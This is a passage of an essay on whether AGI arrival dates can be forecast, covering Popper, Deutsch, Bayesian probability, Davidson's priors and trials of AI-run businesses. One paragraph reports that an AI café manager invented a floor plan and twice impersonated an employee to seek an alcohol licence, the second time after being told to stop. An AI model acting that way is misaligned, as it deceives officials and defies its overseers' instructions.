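The American atomic bomb project illustrates both. In December 1944 its director, General Leslie Groves, reported that the first gun-type bomb should be ready about August 1, 1945, and it was. The physics of that design was well understood, and the date depended mainly on how fast factories could enrich uranium. In the same memorandum Groves gave up his earlier hope of an implosion bomb by late spring, because that design had run into scientific difficulties. He predicted the timing of work that was mostly production much better than that of work that still had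 scientific problems to solve.

Even insiders who are close to a breakthrough can misjudge when it will come. Wilbur Wright later recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903. In 1901 they probably knew as much about gliders as anyone alive, but they had not yet done the wind-tunnel tests that showed them how to shape a better wing. An outsider would have been wrong to treat Wilbur's opinion as inside information about the date.

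Staff at an AI company can have better information than Wilbur had, because they may already have a result that the public has not seen. Some at OpenAI did in September 2026, when the company had a stronger model than Astra. If one of them says that a new ability will appear next spring, they may be predicting a release rather than a discovery. Popper's argument doesn't apply to that prediction, since the knowledge already exists and only its publication lies in the future. The argument does apply to forecasts that go beyond what the company already has, as forecasts of AGI usually do.

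Some forecasters claim no method, only a feel for how things are going. Popper's second step covers "rational or scientific methods", so McDonough argues that it does not apply to the historian Oswald Spengler, who claimed to grasp the fate of civilisations by intuition rather than scientific law. By the same reasoning, it does not apply to a company head who has a hunch that AGI will arrive in 2029. This is a weak defence of such forecasts, because once forecasters give up the claim to scientific prediction, other people have little reason to rely on their hunches unless their earlier ones have come true.

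Another objection is that discoveries might follow laws of their own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hudelson argued in 1980 that Popper had shown neither that laws of social development don't exist nor that people cannot know them. If one such law described how the pace of discovery changes as more people and money go into a field, a forecaster could estimate when a discovery would come without knowing what it would be. Popper's answer to historicists was that they mistake trends for laws, and that a trend can stop when the conditions behind it change.

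*The Bright Side*, an excerpt from Deutsch's book, discusses President Kennedy's 1962 promise to reach the moon within the decade. Kennedy said that the rocket would need metal alloys that nobody had yet invented. Deutsch argues that people could reasonably expect the mission to succeed, but that this was not a judgement of probability, since nobody could predict success "until far into the project". By his own account, then, prediction becomes possible once people know what the problems are and have solved most of them. A forecaster who believes that AI has reached that stage disagrees with Deutsch about AI, not about the theory of knowledge.

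Deutsch also speaks well of a political forecast that named a year. In 1970 the Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik published an essay whose title asked whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984, and he answered that it would not. Deutsch told Walker that Amalrik gave explanatory arguments for why the system could not last and was only five years out, though the formal dissolution in 1991 came seven years after Amalrik's date. The collapse of a state surely depends on what people think and learn, so Deutsch's rule about new knowledge ought to cover it. Amalrik also expected the end to come through a war with China, which never happened. If Amalrik's date can be excused because he explained the system's weakness correctly, even though he was wrong about how it would end, the same defence could be made for *AI 2027*. A critic would then have to show what is wrong with its explanation, and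 could not simply object to the year.

### How heavily the date depends on a discovery

Popper wrote that knowledge strongly influences history, not that it determines everything, so his argument leaves many forecasts largely unaffected. Deutsch told Walker that even the orbit of Mars is predictable only if we assume that people never learn how to move the planet and decide to do it. He still considers the prediction sound, because only extreme changes in the human condition would upset it. Forecasts of how many forty-year-olds a country will have in 2040 are similarly sound, barring catastrophe, because those people have already been born.

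AGI is a harder case than either, because it is itself an invention. Still, it needs more than ideas. Let *H* be the date by which companies have enough chips, electricity and money, and *K* the date by which someone has had the last necessary idea. If AGI needs both and nothing else, and arrives as soon as it has them, its date *T* is the later of the two:

*T* = max(*H*, *K*).

If *H* is 2029 and nobody can know *K*, a forecaster can still say that AGI will not arrive before 2029, but cannot give a latest date. If people already have all the ideas they need, then *K* is in the past, *T* equals *H*, and the forecaster can give a date.

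Even the earliest date is less certain than the formula implies. The computing power AGI requires depends on the method, and a new idea might cut it by a factor of ten or a thousand, making *H* earlier too. A forecaster can say that AGI will not arrive before 2029 by the methods people now know, but a Popperian will point out that this qualification greatly weakens the claim.

### The claim that AGI is far off

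The prediction that AGI will not arrive before 2100 implies that nobody will have the necessary ideas in the next 74 years. That is a claim about the future growth of knowledge, and if the argument is sound, it is as much a prophecy as the prediction that AGI will arrive in 2027. In Deutsch's own leading example, Michelson made this kind of mistake when he announced that no discovery was coming.

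Deutsch makes the same point with an old story about a condemned prisoner who wins a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to talk. Many things might save the prisoner within the year, including an idea he has not had yet. He cannot know what that idea will be, so he must not plan as if it will never exist. The same advice would apply to anyone whose plans assume that the missing idea for AGI, if there is one, will stay missing for decades.

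Deutsch's account of difficulty also rules out the inference, made by some critics, that AGI is distant because it is hard. He points out that mathematicians who call a problem hard do not mean that it will probably stay unsolved. They solve hard problems all the time, partly because hard problems attract them, while an easy problem that interests nobody can stay unsolved indefinitely. Someone who believes that AGI requires a deep new theory of the mind has a reason to call it hard, but no basis in that for predicting whether the theory will come in 2027 or 2127. Deutsch has mostly kept to this distinction. In a 2012 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, he called it plausible that a single idea stood between people and AGI, though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever.

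Gary Marcus's forecast that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027 is easier to defend than a claim about the whole century, because it covers only two years and new ideas usually take time to become working products. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in June 2017, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If someone found the missing idea tomorrow and turning it into a finished system took even half as long, Marcus would be right. A strict Popperian could reply that the delay between idea and product also depends on what people know, and that it may shrink. That is true, but it is hard to see how anyone could make even short-term plans by such a strict standard. Marcus's reasoning supports a forecast for the next year or two, but it gets weaker with every year added.

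The argument applies equally to people who say that AGI is certain to come and that only the date is unknown. Marxists once held that position about socialism. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, describes how the Bolshevik theorist Nikolai Bukharin claimed to predict the direction of social change while admitting that he could not predict its timing. Popper's conclusion rules out predicting either. On Deutsch's principles, one can say that no law of physics prevents AGI, so people could build it if they knew how. But whether they ever will depends on their choices as well as their ideas.

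It might still be possible to say which way forecasts tend to err. In a 2011 talk, Deutsch said that attempts to extract unknowable answers from existing knowledge lean towards bad outcomes, presumably because people can imagine a new danger more easily than a remedy not yet invented. *David Deutsch on how to think about the future*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks how anyone could know the direction of the error if the answer is unknowable. One commenter adds that people who know their estimates are too gloomy should adjust them until they no longer know which way they are wrong. Deutsch could reply that an explanation may reveal the direction of a bias without revealing its size. With dates for AGI, though, even the direction is unclear, because forecasters can imagine neither the ideas that would make AGI easier, which would make their dates too late, nor the obstacles that future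 research will uncover, which would make them too early.

Even if all dates are prophecy, people still have to decide what to do. Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, writing about nanotechnology, called predictability "irrelevant" to preparing for the future. In their view, a society needs a stock of knowledge, an ability to learn from experience, close attention to the present and healthy institutions. Deutsch similarly wants policies that people can correct if they prove mistaken. Bostrom, in *The Future of Humanity*, admits that forecasting has serious problems but calls it misguided to abandon prediction altogether. He argues that learning from experience itself relies on a prediction, because it is useful only if the lessons of the past will apply in the future.

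Deutsch's advice works best for decisions that people can easily reverse. An eighteen-year-old who chooses to spend ten years training as a radiologist and changes course in year nine loses most of the time and money spent on training. The student cannot make that choice without treating some dates for AGI as more likely than others.

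## Whether AGI still needs a conceptual breakthrough

Popper's argument counts against dates for AGI only if AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet. Deutsch argued that it does in *Creative blocks*, his 2012 essay for *Aeon*. He thinks AGI is possible because a universal computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical process, including those in a brain, so some program must be able to do whatever a brain does. But he thinks nobody understands how that program would work, and he wrote that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades.

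### Why Deutsch wants a theory first

Deutsch identifies general intelligence with the ability to create new explanations. He argues that programmers cannot produce this ability in the usual way, because nobody can specify it by its outputs. A client who wants a program to convert temperatures can specify the correct output for each input, and the programmers can test the program against those outputs. But a client who wants a program to explain dark matter, the unseen matter that astronomers infer from its gravity, could list the acceptable explanations only by thinking of them first, and a program that printed one of them would not have created it. The programmers therefore need to know how minds create explanations, which Deutsch considers a problem for philosophy before it is one for engineering.

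He also denies that a machine could reach explanations by generalising from data. He had seen thousands of dates, all with years beginning with 19, yet he was not surprised when years began with 20, because he understood how calendars work. Following Popper, he thinks people gain such understanding by guessing at explanations and then criticising their guesses.

Neither example proves as much as Deutsch wants. People can often recognise a good explanation that they could not have listed. Physicists can check a new theory of dark matter against observations, so a program could in principle generate theories and keep the ones that pass. Deutsch's defenders can answer that there are far too many possible theories to try at random, and that nobody knows how people ignore nearly all of them. That is a good answer, but it makes creativity a matter of efficient search, which engineers might improve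 gradually. The calendar example shows only that crude generalisation fails, because a system that had learned arithmetic as well as dates would expect 2000 to follow 1999.

Another difficulty with demanding a theory first is that evolution produced human creativity without one. In Sana's *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview from September 2025, Deutsch suggests that creativity evolved to help early humans take in each other's cultural knowledge, and that for a very long time they rarely used it to invent anything. If he is right, general creativity arose as a by-product of selection for something else. People who expect AGI from larger language models hope it will similarly arise as a by-product of training on human writing. One follower of Deutsch, in *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, likens that hope to spontaneous generation, the old belief that living things can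 arise from dead matter. Evolution also had an enormous amount of time, and training may not repeat its success.

### What Deutsch makes of language models

Deutsch likes language models as tools. He told Sana that he writes perhaps twice as fast with them and that they are going in "a great direction", but one "almost the opposite" of AGI. Siskin, in *Knowledge Creation and AI*, reports the same contrast from a talk Deutsch gave by video link. An ordinary program improves by doing what its users want more reliably, whereas an AGI would decide for itself what to think about. Deutsch says in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence* that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations". His 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment* argues for leaving an AGI free to conjecture.

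In a December 2025 interview, Deutsch said that AI researchers were hyping AGI, that they were "nowhere near achieving" it and that existing language models were not the way to get there (The Spectator Australia, *David Deutsch*, 2025). "Nowhere near" makes more sense as a comment on how little anyone understands than as a forecast that AGI is many years off, which would contradict his own argument. He had already told Sana that he could not estimate whether AGI would come slowly or fast until someone found "the key", which supports this reading. Siskin also reports that he called AGI inevitable, which is harder to reconcile with the view that nobody can foresee what people will come to know.

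On September 24, 2025, Sam Altman asked Deutsch whether a future model, GPT-8, would count as AGI if it worked out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would reconcile gravity with quantum physics. The model would also have to be able to tell the story of how it did so and why it chose that problem, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI*. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* quotes Deutsch's reply: "I think it would, yes." OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of Freiberger (2026), *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?*, would not pass this test, because mathematicians had chosen that problem long before.

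Deutsch's answer means that his claim that AGI requires a theory could be proved wrong, which Popper would have approved of. He had told Sana that the sign of AGI would be a book or paper explaining general intelligence, rather than anything in the machine. If GPT-8, presumably a descendant of today's language models, passed Altman's test and nobody had published such a theory, engineers would have built an AGI without the understanding that Deutsch says they need. Passing would not satisfy every definition of AGI, though, since a system could solve quantum gravity and still be bad at other work, such as accounting.

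### Weaker claims that something is missing

Many people in AI think current systems lack something important, but don't think the missing piece is a theory of the mind. In the July 2026 podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin recalls that in October 2025 they thought AI would not do significant jobs until it became a hundred times more reliable, could keep learning from experience (continual learning), or was redesigned in some other major way. Others wanted a world model, an internal picture of how things work that a system can use to predict the results of its actions.

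Some critics think the field is heading in the wrong direction. François Chollet said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, a remark that Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (2026) revived in October. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that AI does not think or reason as humans do. Her argument bears on AGI only if a system must reason as humans do to match their results.

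A list of missing abilities does not establish that AGI needs a conceptual breakthrough, because researchers can agree that an ability is missing and disagree about what it would take to add it. Engineers may be able to improve reliability by doing more of what they already do. Continual learning might need a new idea, or a simple substitute, such as letting a model keep notes and read them later, might be good enough.

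The same caution applies to the best-known evidence of expert doubt, a survey of 475 people for a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in AAAI (2025). Of the respondents, 67% worked in universities and 19% in companies. According to an online summary by Teun van der Weij, 76% thought that scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. The question covered all current approaches to AI, not only language models. But it asked about scaling them, so a researcher who expected AGI to need ordinary improvements in training, and no conceptual breakthrough, could also have answered "unlikely".

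Respondents also chose which of the report's themes to answer questions on. Only 31% answered those on embodied AI (machines that act in the physical world), so the 76% may not be a share of all 475. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* places the panel's work between summer 2024 and spring 2025. It also lists weaknesses the researchers found in long-term planning, continual learning, memory of particular events and causal reasoning.

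The panel's own report is less sceptical in its chapter on embodied AI, which says that researchers may already have "some (or most?)" of the building blocks for an agent with human-level performance across many tasks. The chapter reports "no intrinsic obstacles" so far.

### The coding agents of late 2025

The opposing view is that AGI needs only known methods, more computing power and a lot of engineering. The best evidence for this view came a few months after the survey. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and said that making them work would take another decade. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote, "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer." The main reason was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Tens of thousands of programmers soon reported that it could finish substantial projects on its own, and some posted whole games and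 apps that it had built over 10 or 20 hours from one short prompt.

Wiblin could find no progress in those months on continual learning, world models or any of the other supposed blockers. His explanation is that companies used more data and computing power, and that errors at each step became rare enough for long tasks to succeed. A small calculation shows how that could look like a sudden leap. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes a task of *n* steps with probability

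*p*ⁿ.

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing a hundred-step task, and at 99.9% the chance rises to 90%. Better accuracy per step can therefore turn an agent too unreliable to use into one worth delegating to, without any new idea about how minds work.

This is strong evidence against the claim that useful coding agents would have to wait for continual learning. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because a manager or a scientist may need an ability that programmers can do without. Wiblin also had access only to what companies had made public.

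It is also unclear whether "known methods" had stayed the same. The research group Epoch AI combines about 40 benchmarks into a single index of AI capability. Wiblin reports that the index rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024, then two to three times as fast once reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. Companies train these models partly by reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, software checks which ones worked, and training strengthens whatever led to success. People can attribute the rapid progress since 2024 to a discovery if they consider this approach a new idea, or to continued scaling if they consider it a refinement. A forecaster who says that no breakthrough is needed should therefore explain what would count as one.

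### Clean tasks and messy ones

Reinforcement learning of this kind works best where software can check the answer quickly, as in code and mathematics. Much other work is messier. A chief executive has to decide what deserves attention, may wait months to see the effects of a decision, and may never learn whether another choice would have been better. AI is much worse at such work, and Wiblin regards this as the strongest case against AGI arriving soon.

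Better performance on separate office tasks does not remove the difficulty. OpenAI's GDPval tests models on computer tasks from 44 professions, designed by people with at least 14 years' experience. In September 2025 the best models beat human professionals about 40% of the time. By July 2026 AI graders rated the human's answer above Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. AI graders may favor AI answers more than people would, although less than a year earlier they had rated the human answers higher. The tasks also came with clear instructions, while most jobs involve working out what needs doing.

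Several trials have tried to test something closer to a whole job. Wiblin gives their results as of early July 2026:

| Trial | What AI had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | Run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 | About $10,000 at the end, up from $1,000 a year before; the designers think a good human could make over $60,000 |
| AI Village | Carry out real projects such as fundraising and organising events | $2,000 raised for charity, 23 people at a park event, $200 of merchandise sold |
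| Café in Stockholm | Manage a real café with two baristas | $10,378 in sales; bank balance down from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months |
| Shop in San Francisco | Manage a real shop | Bank balance down from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months |
| AA-Briefcase | Do a month's work in fields such as product management | The best model met every requirement in about 3% of tasks |

The company Andon Labs set up both the café and the shop. Mona, the café's AI manager, found electricity and broadband suppliers and dealt with Swedish bureaucracy. It also made up a floor plan for its outdoor seating application and ordered 120 eggs for a café that could not cook them. It twice impersonated an Andon Labs employee to seek an alcohol licence, the second time after being told to stop. Luna, which runs the San Francisco shop, handled daily operations fairly well but did almost no long-term strategic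 planning.

The losses are less informative than they look. Most of the shop's money went on San Francisco rent, and most new human-run cafés fail within a few years. Andon Labs had no matching café under a human manager, so nobody can say how much of the loss Mona caused. The mistakes are better evidence than the bank balances, because an ordinary manager would not order 120 eggs without a way to cook them. The human comparison in Vending-Bench is its designers' estimate, and some newer models earned less because their developers had trained them not to use ruthless tactics.

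AI has improved at messy work, but nobody has a good way to tell whether the gap with clean work is closing. In the vending-machine results, going from $1,000 to $10,000 covers only 15% of the distance to $60,000 when measured in dollars. Measured in multiples, it covers more than half, because AI has made a tenfold gain and has a sixfold gain left. A forecaster who expects steady percentage growth will therefore predict human-level performance sooner than one who expects steady growth in dollars.

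The gap has two plausible causes, and the trials so far fit both. Companies may have given models too little practice at messy work because feedback on it is slow and unclear, in which case better simulations and more training might close the gap. Or models may lack an ability that no amount of such practice would give them, such as learning a strange new situation from a few examples.

### What would tell the two views apart

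The most useful experiment would be to train models with more and more computing power on checkable tasks alone, then test them on messy work they had never practised. Steadily rising scores on the messy work would favour the view that known methods suffice, while models that became superhuman at programming but stayed mediocre at running a shop would suggest that something is missing. Wiblin calls this spillover from checkable tasks to messy work one of the main unresolved questions about timelines, and suspects that AI companies may know more about it than they publish.

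He says that profitable AI-run shops, able to compete with human managers, would convince him that AI was close to doing entire jobs. If AI achieved this without any advance in continual learning, the people who had called continual learning indispensable would have to revise their position. Deutsch would not have to revise his, because he could put much of shopkeeping in the same category as mental arithmetic, one of many things he told Sana people do without creating knowledge. He would change his mind about what language models can become only if one of their successors found a new explanation for a problem it had chosen itself.

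If companies build AGI with known methods, that will show that it did not need a conceptual breakthrough. Not having built it by 2028 would be much weaker evidence for the opposite view, because supporters of scaling could still say that the next model needed to be larger. They could make their view easier to test by saying in advance how much computing power should be enough, and for which tasks.

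AI might also supply a missing idea. *When AI builds itself* reports that in cases where Anthropic's researchers believed they had taken a wrong turn, the company's Mythos model would have suggested a better direction 64% of the time. In cases where they thought they had chosen well, it would have done so 20% of the time. Other AI systems judged the suggestions, and choosing a better direction for a project is a smaller achievement than inventing a new theory. Still, the result gives some reason to expect AI to speed up the search. Nobody knows how long the search would take even with this help, so the result can't be used to predict a date for the discovery.

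### Which forecasts each answer allows

If known methods are enough to build AGI, a forecaster can derive a date for it from the growth of computing power and other stated conditions, and Popper's objection to prophecy does not apply. If AGI needs a conceptual breakthrough, such a calculation omits the time needed to find the missing idea.

Most forecasters are unsure which situation they are in, and their dates mix the two. Wiblin thinks that fully automated AI research could plausibly become possible in 2028 if trends continue. He also sees a very real chance of waiting until the mid-2030s, partly because present methods may be bad at teaching some crucial ability. Let *w* be a forecaster's credence that known methods suffice, *F* the chance of AGI by a given year if they do, and *G* the chance by that year if they do not. The overall chance is then

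*wF* + (1 − *w*)*G*.

The credence *w* concerns an unknown fact about existing methods, so Popper's argument about future knowledge does not rule it out, even if Deutsch objects to all such numbers. But *G* depends on when somebody will have an idea that nobody has had. Suppose a forecaster sets *w* at 0.5 and thinks that known methods, if they suffice, have a 60% chance of producing AGI by 2030. The overall chance of AGI by then is between 30%, if the missing idea is certain not to arrive and become a working system in time, and 80%, if it is certain to. To give a single figure, the forecaster has to estimate *G*.

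## Whether an unsolved problem can be given a probability

*G* is the hardest quantity in that sum to estimate, because nobody can inspect an idea that does not exist yet. Bayesians, who measure belief by probabilities, think a forecaster can still put a number on it. Deutsch and other Popperians think such a number is meaningless. Others accept such numbers in general but doubt that governments should act on them.

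### What a credence commits someone to

Bayesians hold that a person can have a credence in any clear statement, even without a record of similar past events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* uses the example of a person's next conference talk going well. The same reasoning applies to the statement that AGI will arrive by 2040.

The usual argument that credences should obey the laws of probability is that someone whose credences break those laws can be offered bets that together guarantee a loss. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019), which also raises objections to the argument, gives the example of Joachim, who is 60% confident that Sarah is an astrophysicist and a climate activist, but only 30% confident that she is an astrophysicist. Suppose he will buy or sell any bet at the price his credence implies. A bookmaker sells him,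 for 60p, a ticket that pays £1 if Sarah is both, and buys from him, for 30p, a ticket that pays £1 if she is an astrophysicist. Joachim is now 30p down. If his ticket pays, so does the bookmaker's, so he loses at least 30p whatever is true of Sarah. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

Another argument uses accuracy instead of money. If Joachim changed both credences to 45%, his total Brier score would improve in every possible case. It would fall from 0.65 to 0.605 if Sarah is both, from 0.85 to 0.505 if she is only an astrophysicist, and from 0.45 to 0.405 if she is not an astrophysicist. Nielsen (2022), in *Accuracy and Probabilism in Infinite Domains*, notes that the best accuracy arguments cover only people with credences in finitely many statements, a limit that Dutch book arguments do not share.

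Both arguments establish little more than that a forecaster's probabilities must be consistent. Someone who gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2030 can't consistently give it a 30% chance by 2040, since anything that has arrived by 2030 has also arrived by 2040. But a forecaster who says 4% by 2030 and 10% by 2040 is as consistent as one who says 40% and 70%, so neither argument helps in choosing a value for *G*.

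### A number without an explanation

Deutsch rejects the idea that knowledge grows by raising people's credence in true theories. He does not object to Bayes' theorem, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and he told Walker that he was not aware of any quarrel with Bayesian decision theory. A reader in an online discussion thread, *Bayesian Epistemology*, quotes one of his arguments. The statement "the sun is powered by nuclear fusion" is an explanation, but its denial, "the sun is not powered by nuclear fusion", is not. Credences in a statement and its denial must add up to 1, so whenever a theory has a credence below a half, its denial has a higher credence even though it explains nothing.

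This is a serious objection to ranking scientific theories by credence, but it hardly affects predictions of dates. Neither "AGI will arrive by 2040" nor its denial explains anything, so neither has an explanatory advantage that probabilities could misrepresent.

Vaden Masrani, who trained in Bayesian machine learning and became a follower of Popper, makes an argument about dates. His *Probabilities Without Measurements* extends Popper's case to probabilities, as Deutsch does. Masrani argues that a forecaster has to spread probabilities over a set of possible events, and nobody knows what is in the set.

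Masrani's argument isn't decisive, because a forecaster doesn't have to list every route to AGI. Once AGI is defined, the question of whether it will arrive by 2040 has only two answers, whatever new ideas emerge. But because some routes are unknown, the forecaster has no obvious way to work out the probability. The argument is therefore a better reason to ask where a probability came from than to conclude that there can't be one.

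The philosopher Toby Ord adopted the expert community's estimate of about a one in two chance that AI able to outperform humans at almost every task would arrive within the century. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Masrani imagines replying, as another expert, that the chance is 0.00001%. He argues that nobody would learn anything from this, because the numbers reflect only how confident each speaker feels when no data or simulation constrains them.

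A Bayesian can agree that a number alone is a poor argument and still want one alongside the reasons. Two people may accept the same considerations about AI but disagree about how strong they are overall, and their numbers would show this disagreement even if their reasons didn't. The numbers can also be scored later. Ben Chugg, who hosts a podcast with Masrani, would rather evaluate a forecaster's arguments directly than trust past performance. That is a good policy for readers who can follow the arguments, but it is less useful to those who can't tell which of two experts is mistaken.

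Chugg and Masrani debated the podcaster Liron Shapira in November 2024, in an episode transcribed as *Is P(doom) meaningful*. P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Chugg declined to give a figure because it would vary wildly from day to day. Masrani would not say whether the chance of human extinction in the next hundred years, from any cause, was above one in a million. Shapira then asked whether humanity was walking on a solid bridge or a rickety one. Masrani said it was solid, and agreed that he would not have said so at the height of the Cuban missile crisis.

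Masrani therefore has degrees of confidence, which he offered to describe in words. He objects to putting them on the same scale as asteroid strikes, because a shared scale invites comparisons between things that should not be compared. A Bayesian would ask whether he thinks AGI by 2040 is more or less likely than drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. If he kept answering as the number of balls changed, his answers would amount to a probability. If he refused, he would have to explain how he compares risks when he needs to choose between them.

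### Whether every choice hides a number

Masrani quotes a story by the blogger Scott Alexander in which NASA warns the President that a flying saucer will land within a day. Nobody has a statistical model of alien visits, but the President would probably put the military on alert and would not alert the banana plantations. Alexander concludes that the President must think the aliens are more likely to attack than to ask for bananas.

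Masrani replies that the President would think of options, criticise them, ask advisers to do the same, and choose whichever survived. The President would immediately reject alerting the plantations because it would accomplish nothing. Masrani adds that comparing probabilities does not help anyone think of options. When a friend was deciding whether to quit a job, he suggested going part-time or taking leave, neither of which was on the friend's list.

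The advice about new options is good, and a Bayesian can follow it. But the criticism of the banana plan works only because aliens are unlikely to want bananas, so it implicitly relies on a judgement of likelihood. *Re longtermism*, a reply to Masrani on the Effective Altruism Forum, concedes that people can deny having numerical beliefs, but argues that they will find it much harder to deny that their willingness to bet, meaning the worst odds they would accept, behaves like a number.

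Suppose a college can spend £1 million now on redesigning its courses, which will save it £10 million if AGI arrives by 2035 and nothing otherwise. If it cares only about its average financial result, it should spend the money when the chance of AGI by then is above 10%. A college that declines is acting as if the chance were lower, even if nobody there has mentioned a probability. But that chance could be 9% or 0.01%, and the college may have declined for another reason, such as having no cash. The choices of people who refuse to state a probability therefore imply a limit on it, but seldom an exact value.

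Some people who ask for such probabilities make only modest claims about them. One organiser of a contest on the probability of AGI by 2043 told the blogger Trevor Klee that giving a probability was "thoughtfully explaining your bets", not science.

### Davidson's calculation from near-ignorance

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the most careful attempt to estimate the probability of AGI while assuming almost nothing about how to build it. Davidson imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Each year this person hears how much effort has gone into AI and that AGI has not arrived. Davidson asks how likely they should then think AGI is.

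Davidson begins with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Laplace assumed that it rises each day with some fixed but unknown chance, and that at the start every value of that chance is equally plausible. After *N* sunrises and no failures, the probability of another is (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). This equals the share of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days, one with a sunrise and one without. The rule can be applied to AGI by counting each year without it as a failed trial. After *n* failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2).

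With no failures yet, this gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. Davidson's remedy is to keep the one imaginary success (a "virtual success") but to place it among *k* imaginary trials instead of two. The chance in the first year is then 1/*k*, and after *n* real failures the chance in the next year is 1/(*k* + *n*). The probability of failing for another *m* years is

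(*k* + *n* − 1)/(*k* + *n*) × (*k* + *n*)/(*k* + *n* + 1) × … × (*k* + *n* + *m* − 2)/(*k* + *n* + *m* − 1).

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, leaving (*k* + *n* − 1)/(*k* + *n* + *m* − 1). The chance of success within *m* years is one minus that, or

*m*/(*k* − 1 + *n* + *m*).

If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, which Brockman would dispute, there have been 70 failures since 1957. For the 14 years to the end of 2040, the formula gives these results:

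| *k* | Chance in the first year | Year by which someone in 1956 would have seen even odds | Chance of AGI in 2027–2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Laplace) | 50% | 1957 | 16.5% |
| 50 | 2% | 2005 | 10.5% |
| 100 | 1% | 2055 | 7.7% |
| 300 | 0.33% | 2255 | 3.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2955 | 1.3% |

Davidson prefers a *k* between 100 and 1,000, with a central value of 300. Raising *k* from 50 to 300 cuts the chance by almost two-thirds, so the answer depends heavily on how hard AGI seemed before anyone had tried to build it. With *k* at 300, the decades of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/370. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the method, objected that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial", let alone to give it a sensible probability.

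With yearly trials since 1956 and one virtual success, the formula also cannot give AGI more than about a 17% chance of arriving by 2040, whatever the value of *k*. Anyone who thinks AGI is likelier than that has to use evidence the method leaves out, above all what AI systems can already do. Between the end of 2020 and the end of 2026, AI went from GPT-3 to Astra, while the yearly chance for *k* = 300 fell from 1/364 to 1/370. That change is reasonable for someone who knows only that six more years have passed without AGI. For everyone else, the result is at most a starting point to revise, which is how Davidson presents it.

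### What counts as a trial

A trial does not have to be a year. Using months in Laplace's rule would raise the absurd ten-year figure from 91% to 99%, although it would barely change the chance for 2027–2040, because by now the real failures far outnumber the imaginary trials. Davidson's other definitions make more difference. One counts a trial whenever the total number of years that researchers have spent on AI grows by 1%. Another does so whenever the computing power used to develop the largest AI system grows by 1%. A single doubling contains about 70 such trials, so rapid growth packs many chances of success into a few years. Davidson gives the resulting chances of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020:

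| Trial | Low first-trial chance | Central | High | High, counting only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The bottom row relies on an exchange rate between research and computing power. Davidson based the rate on an image-recognition test, where better algorithms had cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 44 in seven years. That is about five and a half doublings, while the total amount of AI research had roughly doubled. So he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computing power. With *k* at 300 for calendar years and a largest training budget of $100 million by 2036, this rate gives a 7% chance of AGI. A rate of one to one would give 13%, and one to ten would give 4.4%. The choice of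 rate can therefore roughly triple the estimate, and an image-recognition test is weak evidence about AGI.

The estimate also depends on the starting date. Someone could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since about 5000 BC. With yearly trials and *k* at 300, counting from then instead of 1956 lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 0.22%. Davidson responds that there was far less technological progress in an ancient year than in a modern one, so ancient years should count for less. On one weighting, all the years from 5000 BC to 1956 count as 139 modern ones, which raises the chance to 3.1%.

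Davidson combined the versions using weights that he says he set by intuition, and arrived at an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Other choices he found plausible gave probabilities from 1% to 18%. A Popperian can fairly say that no explanation of AI produced the 8%, and that the mathematics only converted Davidson's judgements into a number.

The calculation is still useful for showing what other people's numbers imply. *Frozen skills aren't general intelligence* puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at perhaps less than 1 in 10,000. Getting that figure from yearly trials and past failures alone would require a *k* of about 60,000, meaning that someone in 1956 should have expected AGI to take some 60,000 years. The paper relies instead on the claim that every account of how present systems could become AGI so soon assumes something impossible or contradicts itself. Nearly all the confidence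 in the forecast has to come from that claim, so critics can focus on it.

### Mathematical conjectures as a reference class

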